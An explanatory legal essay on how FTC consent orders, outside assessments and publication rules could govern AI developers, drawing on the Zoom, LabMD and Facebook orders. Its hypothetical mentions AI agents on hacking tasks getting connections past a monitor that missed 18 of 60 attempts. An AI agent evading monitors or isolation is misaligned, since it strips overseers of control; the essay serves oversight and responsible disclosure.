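### What a consent order can add

A consent order can create new evidence about a company's future conduct. The FTC's 2021 order against Zoom, the video meeting company, is a useful model because the case began with a claim about security. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should have prevented even Zoom from seeing customers' meetings. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access. The order lasts 20 years and requires:

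- a security programme that includes regular checks for software weaknesses
- an outside assessment covering the first 180 days, then one for every two-year period until 2041, by an assessor the FTC can approve or reject
- a yearly certification of compliance by a senior manager
- reports to the FTC about data breaches
- records of compliance, which Zoom must keep for five years

A similar order could require an AI developer to test its isolation measures before giving agents hacking tasks, to keep the transcripts, and to hire an outside assessor. But two years between assessments is too long for systems that change so quickly, so the order would work better if it required an assessment before each major model release and after each serious incident.

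The order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to have a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague about what the company had to do. An order to keep models "safe" would have the same defect, but one requiring a particular monitoring tool could soon be out of date. The duties must also relate to the violation. A false claim that testing was isolated could justify checks on test environments, but probably not checks on whether a model helps people make weapons.

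Outside assessments can miss serious problems too. Facebook came under a similar 20-year order in 2012, and its assessor, PwC, found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. The public saw only a redacted copy of that assessment, in 2018. During the two years it covered, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. An assessor of an AI developer should therefore run some tests itself instead of relying on the company's description of its controls.

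Facebook later agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the 2012 order. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. An order meant to govern AI safety for 20 years will almost certainly need changes, so it should specify who can make them.

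The FTC can seek a fine if a company breaks an administrative order. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. Compliance reports normally go on the public record, but the company can ask the general counsel to keep parts confidential. A duty to publish evidence, like the one proposed for Workado, would let customers see more than the Zoom order does.

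### Publishing weaknesses and dangerous results

Some of the most useful safety records are also dangerous to publish. A report on a failed safeguard may explain how to defeat it, and a test of a model's ability to help make weapons may contain the answers. Section 6(f) protects business secrets rather than public safety as such, but it does not require the FTC to publish anything. In court, the agency or the developer would have to persuade the judge to seal the dangerous parts.

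The case for publishing a summary is that customers need to know about failures that affect them, and other developers may have the same weakness. A summary would also let the public judge whether the FTC took the problem seriously. If only the agency and the company know about a failed test, nobody else can question a decision to close the case.

Critics of publication could reply that even a short summary helps attackers. If the FTC announced that a particular model was unusually good at finding software flaws, criminals would know which one to try. Publication would also give developers another reason to test less or write vaguely. A summary can also mislead, because a monitor that misses 18 of 60 attempts in a deliberately difficult test may miss a much smaller share in ordinary use.

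Software security researchers deal with part of this problem by giving companies time to fix a flaw before publishing its details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The FTC could adopt a similar delay, but a fixed deadline works less well for AI models. Retraining may not completely remove a weakness, and the same attack may work on other companies' models, in which case the FTC would need to warn those companies before publishing.

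A good compromise is to publish the result without the method. In the hypothetical case, the FTC could say that the monitor missed 18 of 60 attempts in April and that the company reported fixing it in June. It would leave out the type of connection that got through and the instructions the agents received. For a weapons test, it could say whether the model had crossed the developer's own danger threshold without saying which tasks it had completed. The company could add a short reply, since it would not yet have had a chance to defend itself in court.

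The FTC's legal power to publish its findings is clearest for a 6(b) study. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) lists publishing findings among the purposes of such studies. Section 21 also allows the agency to publish the results of an investigation, without trade secrets or confidential business information. But that permission is an exception to the rules for material the FTC obtains when it is not looking for violations, so a developer could argue that it does not cover CID records.

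If the developer consented to disclosure, there would be no dispute, and OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse. 24 Chasa reported that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would put transparency first even when an incident's significance was uncertain. Publishing a summary of a failed test after the repair would be a reasonable way to apply that promise.
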